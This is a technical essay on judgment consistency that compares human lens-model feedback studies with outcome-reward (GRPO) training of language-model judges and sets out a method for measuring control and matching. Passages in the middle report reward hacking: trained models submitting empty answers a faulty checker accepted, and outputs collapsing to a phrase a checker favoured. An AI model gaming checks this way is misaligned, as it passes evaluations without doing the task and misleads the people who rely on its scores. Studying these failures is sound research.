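*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), the largest experiment on feedback, is sometimes cited against cognitive feedback. It tested 972 students in 32 groups. On each of 300 trials, a student saw a square or a triangle drawn with vertical or horizontal bars and predicted whether a left or a right arrow would follow. In one version of the task, the direction of the bars correlated at about 0.6 with the arrow, and shape didn't help predict it. In the other, shape also helped somewhat. Every student saw the correct arrow after every prediction.

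Some students also received a message every 10 or 20 trials. It gave the percentage they had got right, how much weight each cue should have had, how much weight they had been giving each cue, or both sets of weights. Students received messages covering only the most recent trials, messages covering all trials so far, or both.

None of the messages reliably improved accuracy. Students who always followed the better cue would have been right about 82% of the time in the first task and 80% in the second. In the last hundred trials, students with no messages were right 74% of the time in the first task and 71% in the second, while the groups with messages ranged from 70% to 77% and from 66% to 72%. Castellan found no systematic difference in accuracy between the types of message, although messages about weights tended to make performance somewhat worse, especially early on.

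The task had only four combinations of cues, so students met the same case many times. In the last hundred trials of the first task, students who received only outcome feedback gave the better answer to each combination 87% to 89% of the time. A perfectly steady judge with the right rule would have given it every time. These figures are averages over students, so the gap could come from individual students wavering, or from a few students following a wrong rule while most were steady.

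Everyone in the experiment received outcomes, so it can't show whether outcomes reduced consistency. It does show that adding statistics to outcomes may not help. Holzworth and Doherty found the same in their first experiment, where only the groups without outcomes improved.

Castellan's messages may have been part of the problem. Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, set out to explain why extra feedback usually helps when cues and criterion are quantities but often fails, or even hurts, when they are categories. Their three experiments showed that feedback can help with categories too if it lets people work out which outcome each cue value goes with. Castellan's messages gave only each cue's weight. A student who read that direction had a weight of 0.60 learned that the direction of the bars mattered, but not whether vertical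 bars went with the left arrow or the right one. With a quantity, such as the length of an essay, people can at least start by guessing that a higher value on the cue means a higher value on the criterion. Newell and colleagues also found that once participants knew the direction of the cues, they seemed to adopt a linear strategy, even though the environment was not linear.

Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier research in which outcome feedback helped people with simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not with complex and uncertain ones. People also need outcomes to discover that the world has changed. In a 1965 experiment, 29 nurses learned from outcomes how to weigh three cues. After a hundred trials, the experimenters swapped the importance of the most useful cue and the useless one without telling them. The nurses had the new weights in the right order by the third block of 20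 trials after the change. Without outcomes, they would presumably have kept applying the old weights, perhaps very consistently.

It also matters how abstract the laboratory task is. Adelman (1977) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback when the cues had meaningful names. Outcome feedback worked as well as cognitive feedback when the names suggested the true relation between cue and criterion, as "hours of study" would if more hours went with better exam results. When the names suggested the wrong relation, cognitive feedback worked as badly as outcome feedback, unless the experimenter took steps to keep people motivated. When the cues had no meaning, cognitive feedback had its usual advantage over outcome feedback.

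The names given to cues can also affect consistency. Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975) asked 160 undergraduates to predict a number from two cues. Some students saw only "Cue 1" and "Cue 2", while others predicted a loan applicant's credit score from average monthly debt and average number of creditors. The students with meaningful labels were more accurate in both of the study's tasks, but more consistent only in the noisier one. Teachers grading essays and doctors diagnosing patients usually know what their cues mean, so outcome feedback may do less harm at work than in the laboratory.

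Some evidence suggests that the order of training also matters. The women in Steinmann's experiment who had received statistics about both the task and their own performance later made better use of outcome feedback. This seems to conflict with Hammond, Summers and Deane's finding that outcomes impeded people who had task information. Both experiments were tiny, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also matter whether people have practised using the right weights before they see noisy outcomes, or have only been told what the weights are.

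### Five decades of lens model studies

Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis collected results from 78 works published between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. Those counts are from their 2007 working paper. The published version has 249 environments, so its figures may differ slightly. On average, achievement was 0.55, G was 0.81, R_s was 0.80 and the predictability of the environment was 0.79.

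Karelaia and Hogarth could compare the first block of trials with the last in 131 of the environments where people could learn. They measured learning by the change in G·R_s, the judge's own contribution to achievement. The final level in the table is the starting level plus the gain. "Own weights" means feedback about how the judge has been using the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth call this cognitive feedback and treat task information as a separate category.

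| Feedback | Environments | G·R_s at the start | Gain | G·R_s at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Outcomes | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Own weights | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Apart from a small category of other feedback, people with outcomes gained the least. Even people with no feedback gained more, though that row covers only ten environments. These results support Hammond's view of outcomes less strongly than they first appear to, because people with task information started much lower, so they had more room to improve, and they finished at the same level as people with outcomes. The environments in the rows also add up to more than 131, so some groups that received several kinds of feedback must appear in more than one row. Some people in the task-information row may therefore have seen outcomes as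 well.

After Karelaia and Hogarth used regressions to adjust for starting levels and task features, task information was still associated with an additional gain of roughly 0.1 in G·R_s. Outcome feedback and information about one's own weights had no detectable effect on G·R_s, and the researchers attributed the differences between those groups and the no-feedback group entirely to starting levels and tasks. No type of feedback had a detectable effect on the improvement in achievement. On this evidence, outcome feedback doesn't help much or clearly do harm.

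These results don't isolate an effect on control, because the researchers tested feedback's effect only on achievement and the product G·R_s, which can rise even when control (R_s) falls. If outcome feedback raised someone's G from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowered R_s from 0.90 to 0.80, G·R_s would rise from 0.63 to 0.72, and the person would count as having learned. The same gain could come from better weights with no change in control, or from using the old weights more consistently.

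The meta-analysis reports R_s separately for environments where people could learn over several blocks of trials and "stable" ones where they couldn't. R_s was 0.82 in the learning environments and 0.77 in the stable ones. The difference in G was larger, at 0.85 against 0.70. Both differences remained after adjusting for predictability and C. Most of the learning environments used outcome feedback, so these results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that learning from outcomes makes judges erratic. They are compatible with the milder claim that outcomes slow the growth of control. The two kinds of environment also differed in ways the adjustment didn't cover, such as the participants and the kinds of cues.

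Across environments, G and R_s had a correlation of 0.42. In tasks where judges matched the weights well, they also tended to apply them more consistently. If learning the right weights generally made judges less consistent, we would expect a lower or negative correlation, although easy tasks probably raise both G and R_s.

*Cognitive control* also argues more broadly that people know the right weights but can't apply them consistently. The averages support this mainly for tasks with very few cues. In environments with two or three cues, G averaged 0.88 and R_s about 0.80, so people's weights were better than their control, as Hammond and Summers said. With more than three cues, G fell to 0.71 while R_s stayed at 0.81. All the field studies had more than three cues, and in them G averaged 0.74 and R_s averaged 0.84. When there are more cues, people have at least as much trouble finding the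 right weights as applying them consistently.

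## Would the human explanation apply to a model trained by reinforcement learning?

The usual explanation of the human results probably does not apply to a model once training has ended, because it concerns people who are still learning while they judge. In an uncertain task, a good judgment often has a bad outcome. A person who treats every miss as a mistake will keep changing how much weight they give each cue, even when the weights were already right. The weights may be excellent on average, but they vary from case to case, which makes the person's judgments inconsistent. A language model in use has normally stopped learning, and the reward it received in training tends to make its answers steadier. It can still be inconsistent, but for other reasons.

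### A learner that corrects itself after every case

A very simple learner shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is one cue, x, with a bell-shaped distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The criterion is 0.5 times the cue plus random noise with a variance of 0.75. This gives the criterion a variance of 1 and makes R_e 0.5. The learner's judgment is w times the cue, and after each case it sees the outcome and corrects w by a fixed fraction of the error:

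new w = old w + 0.2·x·(outcome − judgment)

Suppose w has already reached 0.5, so that no better judgment is possible. Noise still makes the outcome differ from the judgment by about 0.87 in a typical case, and when x is 1 the learner then moves w by about 0.17. Later updates tend to move w back toward 0.5, but new noise keeps moving it away. Let v be the variance of w around 0.5 once these two effects balance. Each update multiplies the existing deviation by 1 − 0.2x² and adds 0.2·x·noise. The average of (1 − 0.2x²)² is 0.72, and the added term has a variance of 0.04 × 0.75, or 0.03. So v = 0.72v + 0.03, and v is about 0.107.

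The weight is right on average, but the judgments now have a variance of 0.25 + 0.107, and their covariance with the cue is 0.5. R_s is therefore 0.5 ÷ √0.357, or about 0.84. C is zero because the wandering is unrelated to the noise in the next outcome. Achievement falls from 0.50 to 0.42, entirely because of the loss of control.

The size of the loss depends on how strongly the learner reacts to each miss. With a step of 0.02 instead of 0.2, R_s would be 0.98, but the learner would take far longer to find the right weight or notice that it had changed. People who react less to each miss as they gain experience would become steadier with practice, as most people in the experiments did.

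### What happens when the learner stops

If we freeze the learner by showing it no more outcomes, its weight w stops changing, so R_s returns to 1. But w stays where it was, typically about 0.33 away from the right value. The average squared error over many such learners is still exactly 0.75 + 0.107. The error in each learner's weight, which used to vary between cases, is now the same in every case.

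With a single cue, the frozen error doesn't lower G unless w has the wrong sign. It makes the judgments too spread out or too close together, which is conditional bias in Murphy's formula. With several cues, the error can also lower G. Suppose the correct weight for each of two independent cues is 0.5, the noise has a variance of 0.5, and the step is still 0.2. Each weight then varies with a standard deviation of about 0.29. If learning stops when one weight is one standard deviation too high and the other is one too low, the weights are 0.79 and 0.21, R_s is 1, and G is 0.87.

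A second learner, trained on a different sequence of cases, would settle on different judgments. Each learner would give the same judgment every time it was tested on the same case, so the inconsistency would appear only when the learners were compared. Averaging one learner's repeated judgments would not remove its error.

The main difference between the people in the experiments and a deployed language model is that the people were usually still receiving outcomes when experimenters measured their control. A developer normally fixes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before releasing it, so a wrong verdict on one essay has no effect on how the model grades the next. Noise in the training labels may have left the model's cue weights slightly wrong, and a second training run might have left them wrong in another direction, but these errors would not make a single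 model weigh the cues differently from one essay to the next.

Training runs can end very differently even when they use the same recipe. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. In one study, where a language model checked mathematics answers, five of ten such runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers that the checker accepted.

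Outcomes placed in a model's context window, the text it can draw on while answering, are a closer analogue of outcome feedback. Suppose a user asks a model to grade essays one after another in a single conversation and gives it the panel's mark after each. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the record of its grades and the panel's marks can change how it weighs argument or length in the next essay. A model that overreacted to the latest unexpected mark would show the same fault as people. Whether it does so depends on how it uses examples in its context. A test of separate, unrelated cases would not reveal the problem.

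### How GRPO works

Freezing a model's parameters fixes the probability of each verdict, but the verdict can still vary because the model normally samples its words at random. Outcome-only training changes those probabilities. The best-known algorithm for it is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO compares each sampled answer with a group of others to the same question. As Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?*, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

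Most versions also limit how far one update can go, and many add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Mroueh (2025) derived the advantages for rewards of 0 and 1 in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If a fraction p of the answers in a group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). With 4 of 16 answers correct, these are +1.73 and −0.58. With 12 correct, they are +0.58 and −1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes strongly at first and penalizes rare failures strongly later. When all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Mroueh proved that, under mild assumptions and with the penalty included, the probability of success settles above the starting model's.

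A person in a feedback experiment makes one judgment about a case and sees one outcome, whereas GRPO compares many answers to the same case and so acts directly on the variation between them.

### The best policy when labels are noisy

Take a two-way verdict, A or B, and suppose the labels are noisy: whenever this kind of case comes up in training, the label says A with probability q. A model that chooses A earns an average reward of q, and one that chooses B earns 1 − q. Let beta be the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the standard solution for maximizing reward minus such a penalty. Multiply the starting probability of each answer by e raised to the power of its reward divided by beta, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two verdicts this becomes

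log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + (2q − 1)/beta

Suppose q is 0.7, beta is 0.1 and the model starts evenly split. The log-odds rise by 0.4 ÷ 0.1, or 4, so the odds of A become about 55 to 1. The model then chooses A 98% of the time, even though A is the label only 70% of the time.

GRPO's solution is somewhat different because it divides by the standard deviation and uses a different form of penalty. With the same numbers, Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two answers gives 89%. Their general condition gives about 98.5% for very large groups if every answer in a group is scored against the same label. In each version, the model's answers become much more consistent than its labels.

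This is because a model gets less reward if its verdicts on the same case vary. If the labels are A 70% of the time, a model that also chose A 70% of the time would be marked correct in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always chose A would be marked correct in 70%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same labels trains the model to reproduce them, so a perfect imitator would choose A 70% of the time, and two of its verdicts on the same case would agree only 58% of the time. On this calculation, outcome reward should produce a more repeatable judge than imitation does.

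The push is weaker where the labels are close to evenly split. If q is 0.55, the log-odds rise by only 1, and a model that initially chose A half the time would choose it 73% of the time. When q is exactly 0.5, the reward doesn't favour either verdict.

Rad and colleagues reached a similar result by studying how the probabilities change during training. They define J as the rate at which a checker rewards correct answers minus the rate at which it rewards wrong ones. For the noisy labels above, J is 0.7 − 0.3, or 2q − 1. In their idealized model, which has no penalty, wrong answers eventually disappear whenever J is above zero, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. When J is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with randomly corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell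 when it was below.

A negative J can also produce a consistent judge. If most labels for some type of case are wrong, the model learns to give the wrong verdict reliably. Suppose the people who label pairs of answers choose the longer one 70% of the time, whatever its merit. The training algorithm treats this like any other q of 0.7, so the reward makes the model choose the longer answer almost every time. The model ends up more biased than the labellers and resembles Maria.

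### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Gupta and Joshi's review supports this distinction, concluding that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even though the researchers had flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with clean rewards. But another model in the same study collapsed with rewards flipped for 30% of the questions, where the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

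Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, accuracy was 0.6% with a checker that wrongly rewarded a trigger involving "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. In another study, a language-model checker tended to accept openings that sounded like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", so its behaviour was consistent but based on a worthless cue.

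Much of the evidence that training tolerates checker errors comes from experiments in which those errors change during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the researchers drew new errors each time a question came up, and they note that their controlled experiments do not cover a checker's persistent blind spots. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticizes this kind of design because a real checker usually applies a fixed rule and makes the same mistake every time. It found that the usual corrections gave no significant improvement when errors were tied to particular questions.

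Two-way verdicts are especially vulnerable to persistent errors in the labels. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels by whether the model can produce the wrong answer. If the answer key for a mathematics problem contains a wrong number the model never gives, no answer matches the key and the error reinforces nothing. But a judge choosing between A and B can always produce the wrong verdict, so every wrong label can reinforce a wrong verdict.

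### What can still make a trained model inconsistent

Most reasoning models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and they sample that reasoning at random. One run might begin by checking an essay's evidence and another by criticizing its style. A small early difference can change the verdict, even when the model's parameters and the essay are the same.

The reward gives every token (a word or part of a word) the same credit, so it does little to identify which parts of the reasoning helped. Hong and colleagues point out that this includes the tokens where a judge chooses its criteria. Suppose a sound criterion leads to the correct verdict 70% of the time and an irrelevant one 50% of the time. It would take about 46 verdicts under each criterion for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Training can involve many more verdicts than that, so equal credit alone mostly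 delays learning which criterion is better.

A more lasting problem arises when two criteria nearly always favour the same answer in training. If the better-argued essays were also the longer ones, a model judging them would earn the same reward whether it looked at argument or length. It might keep using argument in some runs and length in others. Its verdicts would then be consistent on cases like those in training but erratic on new cases where the better-argued essay is shorter.

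Rad and colleagues' theory suggests that even this randomness may fade. Their model predicts that when several ways of answering earn equal rewards, the one that was most probable at the start eventually replaces the others. The judge would then be consistent on the new cases too, but it would follow whichever criterion it had happened to use most rather than the one that deserved the most weight. Real training stops long before that limit, so the randomness could either remain or fade.

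Training can also make a model's judgments on new cases more repeatable without improving control. Suppose a model chooses A 60% of the time with one wording of a case and 40% of the time with another. Two runs agree 52% of the time if they use the same wording and 48% if they use different ones. If training then strengthens whatever tendency the model already had, it might choose A 98% of the time with the first wording and 2% with the second. Runs with the same wording would now agree 96% of the time, but runs with different wordings would agree only 4% of the time. Reward would correct this on training cases, where both wordings have the same label, but the correction is not guaranteed to carry over to other cases.

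### Training narrows a model's choices

Researchers have measured some of these changes by comparing models before and after training, often using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and zero when it always makes the same choice. According to *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), studies of GRPO-style training consistently report that entropy falls rapidly. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes one explanation to Cui and colleagues, who in 2025 related the change in entropy to a covariance between tokens' probabilities and their updates. When an update mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, entropy falls.

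How much reinforcement learning narrows a model's outputs depends heavily on the starting model. In *DeReason* (2026), entropy fell from about 2.0 to below 0.10 when reinforcement learning began from a pretrained model, mostly in the first 20 steps. A model that had first received supervised fine-tuning started at about 0.30 and declined more slowly. The narrowing also varies between examples. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that first-token entropy fell steadily during training and ended up much lower for examples with high rewards than for those with low ones.

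These figures describe tokens, and *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) explains why average token entropy can mislead. The average mixes reasoning with formatting and successful answers with failures, and it depends on length. A model could phrase its reasoning in many ways and always reach the same verdict, or use nearly identical phrasing each time and reach different verdicts.

A model's choices are easier to observe directly in chess, because the possible moves are explicit. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human games and then on puzzles with one best move at each step. The models wrote out possible continuations before moving, and earned a reward only if every move was correct. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard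 puzzles, it sometimes made correct moves more likely that the model had very rarely chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found that outcome-reward training made a slip in a small model's reasoning less likely to change its final answer, which may help explain how varied reasoning can lead to the same answer. They changed one digit in the last step of each of 193 partial solutions to mathematics problems and asked the model to continue. The original model still reached the correct answer 8.8% of the time. After 100 steps of training, three separately trained versions did so 43% to 53% of the time.

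### One try, many tries and majority votes

Another comparison is between accuracy on a single try and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. If single-try accuracy rises and pass@k barely changes, the model has mostly become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues drew attention to this pattern in 2025 by reporting that starting models overtook their trained versions when both had enough tries. Later results are more mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a clear drop in pass@k at large k for a 14-billion-parameter model, while Lin and colleagues found almost no change when they used the same prompt format and length limit before and after training. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, single-try accuracy rose substantially, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

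*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) showed that many reported reversals were statistically weak. Length limits can also create or hide a reversal by cutting off one model's answers more often than the other's. On 1,060 new competition problems with a generous length limit, two smaller models showed a real loss when given many tries, but two larger ones did not.

| Model | Source | Change on one try (percentage points) | Change in pass@k (percentage points) |
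|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Lin and colleagues | +7.2 | +0.4 (k = 256) |
| Qwen3-14B | *What Broke & Why* | +2.1 | −3.4 (k = 64) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Yang | +7.6 | −2.0 (k = 128) |
| ProRL-1.5B | Yang | +11.4 | −2.1 (k = 128) |
| AceReason-7B | Yang | +5.3 | +0.8 (k = 128) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Yang | +3.7 | −0.1 (k = 128) |

All six models became more accurate when given one try, but none gained as much as a point when given many. They seem to have become more consistent, though pass@k doesn't directly measure how often wrong answers agree with each other.

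Yang found that training improved results on some problems and worsened them on others, which the averages don't show. The starting model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also describes training moving the success rate towards 100% on some problems and lowering it on others. In Yang's data, when both models had many tries, the trained model did worse than the starting model only because of 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On each of these, the trained model kept returning to one wrong answer, in most cases even when Yang began the response with as many as 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning.

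Yang also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Four models trained with GRPO from the same starting model fell behind it when allowed more than about 200 tries, but one that received supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead at every number of tries up to 4,096. Extra training alone therefore does not explain the narrowing.

Majority votes separate scatter from shared error more directly. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tested a model on 134 hard mathematics problems before and after 20 training steps. Single-answer accuracy rose from 18.5% to 37.4%, and the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 rose from 50.3% to 58.5%. Voting added about 32 points before training and 21 afterwards, so more than half of the 19-point gain on single answers came from reduced scatter, and the rest from better majority answers. The trained model was still quite inconsistent, since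 voting helped it so much. However, this run rewarded the model for matching the majority of its own answers rather than for being correct, so it encouraged agreement directly.

Lin and colleagues tried a related reward, for matching the original model's most common answer to each problem. These fixed answers were correct for about 63% of the problems, so the reward favored correct answers to some extent early in training, but late in training it mostly reinforced the wrong ones.

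### Do trained models agree across paraphrases?

Repeated runs on one wording can't show whether a model treats equivalent cases alike. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that systematic changes in the prompt have received comparatively little attention in research on this kind of training. The standard reward doesn't target consistency between equivalent prompts. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) explains that it scores each answer against the correct one for its own prompt. To reward consistency, the researchers had to build a checker that scores a pair of answers, one to the original question and one to an altered version.

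Lin and colleagues' results hint that training can reduce sensitivity to the prompt. Before training, their model solved 61% of the harder problems on one try when the prompt format let it think first, and 26% when the format suppressed this. After training under the second format, it solved 69% with the first format and 63% with the second, narrowing the gap to 6 points. But these are averages, so they don't show how often the model gave the same answer to the same problem under both formats. The formats also had different length limits, and changing the format is not the same as paraphrasing the question.

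Almost all of these before-and-after measurements also come from tasks with a definite correct answer. The human experiments found problems in tasks where even the best judgment was often wrong. For such tasks, the argument that outcome reward makes a model more consistent relies mainly on the mathematics and on studies of corrupted rewards, and those studies mostly measured accuracy rather than consistency.

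## How can control and matching be measured in a trained model?

An analyst can measure control and matching by fitting the two regressions that psychologists use for people, provided the model judges every case more than once. Without repeats, the analyst cannot tell from R_s alone whether a judge is erratic or consistently follows a complicated rule. Repeats are awkward with people, who may remember an essay and the mark they gave it. A language model normally starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so an analyst can give it the same essay in ten separate conversations and get ten independent judgments.

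### The procedure

1. Collect a few hundred cases that the model did not see in training, with known cue values and a known criterion.
2. Have the model judge each case at least twice, in separate conversations with the same wording and settings.
3. Using the same cues, fit one regression to the criterion and another to the model's judgments.
4. Cross-validate. Fit the weights on nine tenths of the cases, predict the remaining tenth, and rotate until every case has a prediction from weights that it did not help to fit.
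5. Correlate the two sets of predictions to get G, the two sets of leftovers to get C, and the model's judgments with their own predictions to get R_s. Correlate first and second judgments of the same cases to get repeatability.
6. Resample the cases with replacement, keeping all the judgments of a case together, and recompute everything a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

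The cases can be artificial or real. *Represented but misread* used real chat messages and computed 34 properties of each, such as readability and word frequency. The criterion was whether a person or an AI had written the message. Another judge's decisions can also serve as the criterion. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model to check whether language models weight cues in the same direction and to the same degree as organizations do.

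Cross-validation matters because a regression always fits some noise. If k useless cues describe n cases, R² averages about k/(n − 1), so 34 useless cues and 300 messages give an R of about 0.34. In *Represented but misread*, R_e fell from 0.56 to 0.40 under cross-validation. The risk is worse with more cues. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which 16 insurance managers judged 200 profiles with 66 cues each. Useless cues would have given an R of about 0.58, so only the cross-validated R_s values, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, are very informative. The lens model equation holds exactly only for the values without cross-validation, so both sets are worth reporting.

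For a fixed number of calls to the model, more cases usually give more precise estimates than more repeats. Suppose 15% of the variance in a model's judgments is steady variation that the cues don't explain, and another 25% is noise. With n cases and m judgments of each, the sampling variance of a fitted weight is roughly proportional to (0.15 + 0.25/m)/n. With 1,000 calls, judging 500 cases twice each gives 0.00055, while judging 100 cases ten times each gives 0.00175, about three times as much. Two judgments per case are also enough to estimate repeatability. If the true repeatability is 0.75, 500 cases give a 95% interval of about ±0.04.

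The resampling has to keep related cases together. Ten judgments of one essay give less information than one judgment each of ten essays, and several answers to one question may all be affected by whatever makes that question hard. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) resampled whole questions for this reason. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) resampled 300 responses individually, although they came from only 100 questions, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

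### Splitting R_s into repeatability and fit

Suppose a weighted sum of the listed cues explains 60% of the variance in a model's scores. Another 15% is also consistent across repeated judgments of the same case, but comes from nonlinear use of the cues or from something the analyst didn't list. The remaining 25% is noise that changes each time the model judges the case.

With one judgment per case, R_s is √0.60, or 0.77. Averaging ten judgments of each case cuts the noise to 2.5% and raises R_s to √(0.60/0.775), or 0.88. With more repeats, it would approach √(0.60/0.75), or 0.89. Two studies of the same model could therefore report quite different levels of control just because one of them averaged.

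The fix is to separate the noise from the rest. Write a single judgment as L + N + E, where L is the linear part, N is the steady part that the weighted sum misses, and E is the noise. Scale the judgments so that their variance is 1. Two judgments of the same case share L and N but not E, so their correlation is Var(L) + Var(N), which is 0.75 here. Call L + N the model's stable policy, meaning the average judgment it would give a case over endless repeats. The correlation between that policy and the weighted sum is √(Var(L) ÷ (Var(L) + Var(N))), or 0.89. Since R_s is √Var(L), it follows that

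R_s = √repeatability × fit of the stable policy

0.77 = 0.87 × 0.89

Only repeatability measures erratic judgment. A model that gave the same judgment each time it saw the same case, but followed a complicated rule with a fit of 0.77, would have the same R_s as an erratic model with that fit.

Neuroscientists face the same problem, because a neuron responds differently to the same sound each time. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, point out that a correlation of 0.5 between a model's predictions and a neuron's responses could mean an excellent model of noisy data or a poor model of clean data. They recommend dividing the raw correlation by the highest one that the noise allows. *Temporal recurrence as a general mechanism to explain neural responses* gives a convenient formula for the steady variance when there are M repeats:

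steady variance = (variance of the case totals − sum of the M separate variances) ÷ (M(M − 1))

With ten repeats in the example, the case totals have a variance of 77.5 and the ten separate variances add up to 10, so the result is (77.5 − 10)/90 = 0.75, as before.

Researchers can't make this split from a single judgment per case, so they have relied on opposite assumptions. *Temporal recurrence* treats single recordings as fully repeatable, which for a judge would mean attributing all the scatter to a complicated rule. Kahneman and his co-authors call the variation in one judge's verdicts between occasions "occasion noise". Doherty and colleagues estimate it as 1 − R_s², which gives 0.40 in the example, when the true figure is 0.25. They also describe a better design, in which 42 university staff assigned salaries to 175 profiles, 25 of which appeared twice.

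Noise also hides valid knowledge, because it can't correlate with anything in the criterion. It makes up 25 of the 40 points of variance that the weighted sum misses, so even if the steady leftover matched the criterion's leftover perfectly, C from single judgments would be only √(15/40), or 0.61. Averaging ten judgments would raise it to √(15/17.5), or 0.93. A rise in C after training might therefore mean only that the model has become steadier.

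### Is answer order noise or a badly weighted cue?

Whether a behaviour counts as erratic depends on what the analyst holds fixed, such as the order in which two answers are shown. Shaik and colleagues gave four small judge models 100 pairs of answers. No model changed a verdict when it was given a pair again in the same order, but swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

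Suppose a model gives a graded preference for answer A over answer B. The difference in quality accounts for 64% of the variance in the preference, and whether A comes first accounts for the other 36%. The order is random, and the criterion depends only on quality.

| What the analyst does with order | Repeatability | R_s | G | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffles it on every repeat and leaves it out of the regressions | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Erratic judgment |
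| Keeps each pair's order on repeats and leaves it out of the regressions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | A complicated rule |
| Includes it as a cue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | A wrongly weighted cue |
| Averages both orders of every pair | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |

If the analyst doesn't average, G·R_s is 0.80. The model is equally inaccurate either way, and only the name of the fault changes. To someone who sees the answers in an arbitrary order, the model's lean towards the first answer looks like inconsistency. A developer who wants to remove the lean is better off treating it as bias, because swapping the answers cancels it, while repeating the same order does not. In a study of training, which option the analyst chooses matters less than choosing it in advance and applying it equally to every version of the model. Otherwise, a change in how the analyst handles order could be mistaken for an effect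 of training.

The effect of order can also vary from pair to pair. Shaik and colleagues note that one can't tell from a flipped verdict whether a judge consistently favours one position or reacts to position in a way specific to that comparison. If the analyst includes order as a cue, its weight measures the constant preference, and the case-specific effects remain in the residual. The two are harder to separate when verdicts are binary, because even a constant preference flips only pairs that were already close.

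The wording of the instructions also affects measured consistency. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* simulated three models scoring 120 responses with four versions of the same instructions, five times each. Its variance components imply that two runs of one model with the same wording would correlate at 0.93. The correlation would fall to 0.84 if the wording changed between runs, and to 0.74 if the model changed as well. For a study of one trained model, 0.84 is probably the most useful figure, since the wording should rarely matter. Averaging scores from four calls with different wordings would raise it to 0.96, while averaging four calls with the same wording would raise it to only 0.89.

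The tutorial warns that a paraphrase that adds a criterion measures something different, and recommends using six to ten paraphrases that two experts have checked. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, generated paraphrases by translating each prompt through a series of languages and back into English. They then divided the variance in the model's responses into the parts due to intent, phrasing and other factors.

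Separating the effect of wording from that of randomness requires varying each one. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran one wording with ten random seeds, and separately ran 30 wordings with random sampling turned off. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each wording of each item once, so its measured prompt effects include any remaining run-to-run noise.

### Pitfalls

Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its words. If the verdict is a single word with no reasoning before it, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. A model that chose A 70% of the time would then choose it 84% of the time, and the chance that two of its verdicts agree would rise from 58% to 74%. Outcome-only training can sharpen a model's choices similarly, so it is worth also testing the untrained model at several lower temperatures. If one of them reproduces the trained model's repeatability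 and G, training has done nothing for its judgments that a lower temperature couldn't do. A low temperature doesn't reduce variation between wordings, as the tutorial on prompts and runs explains.

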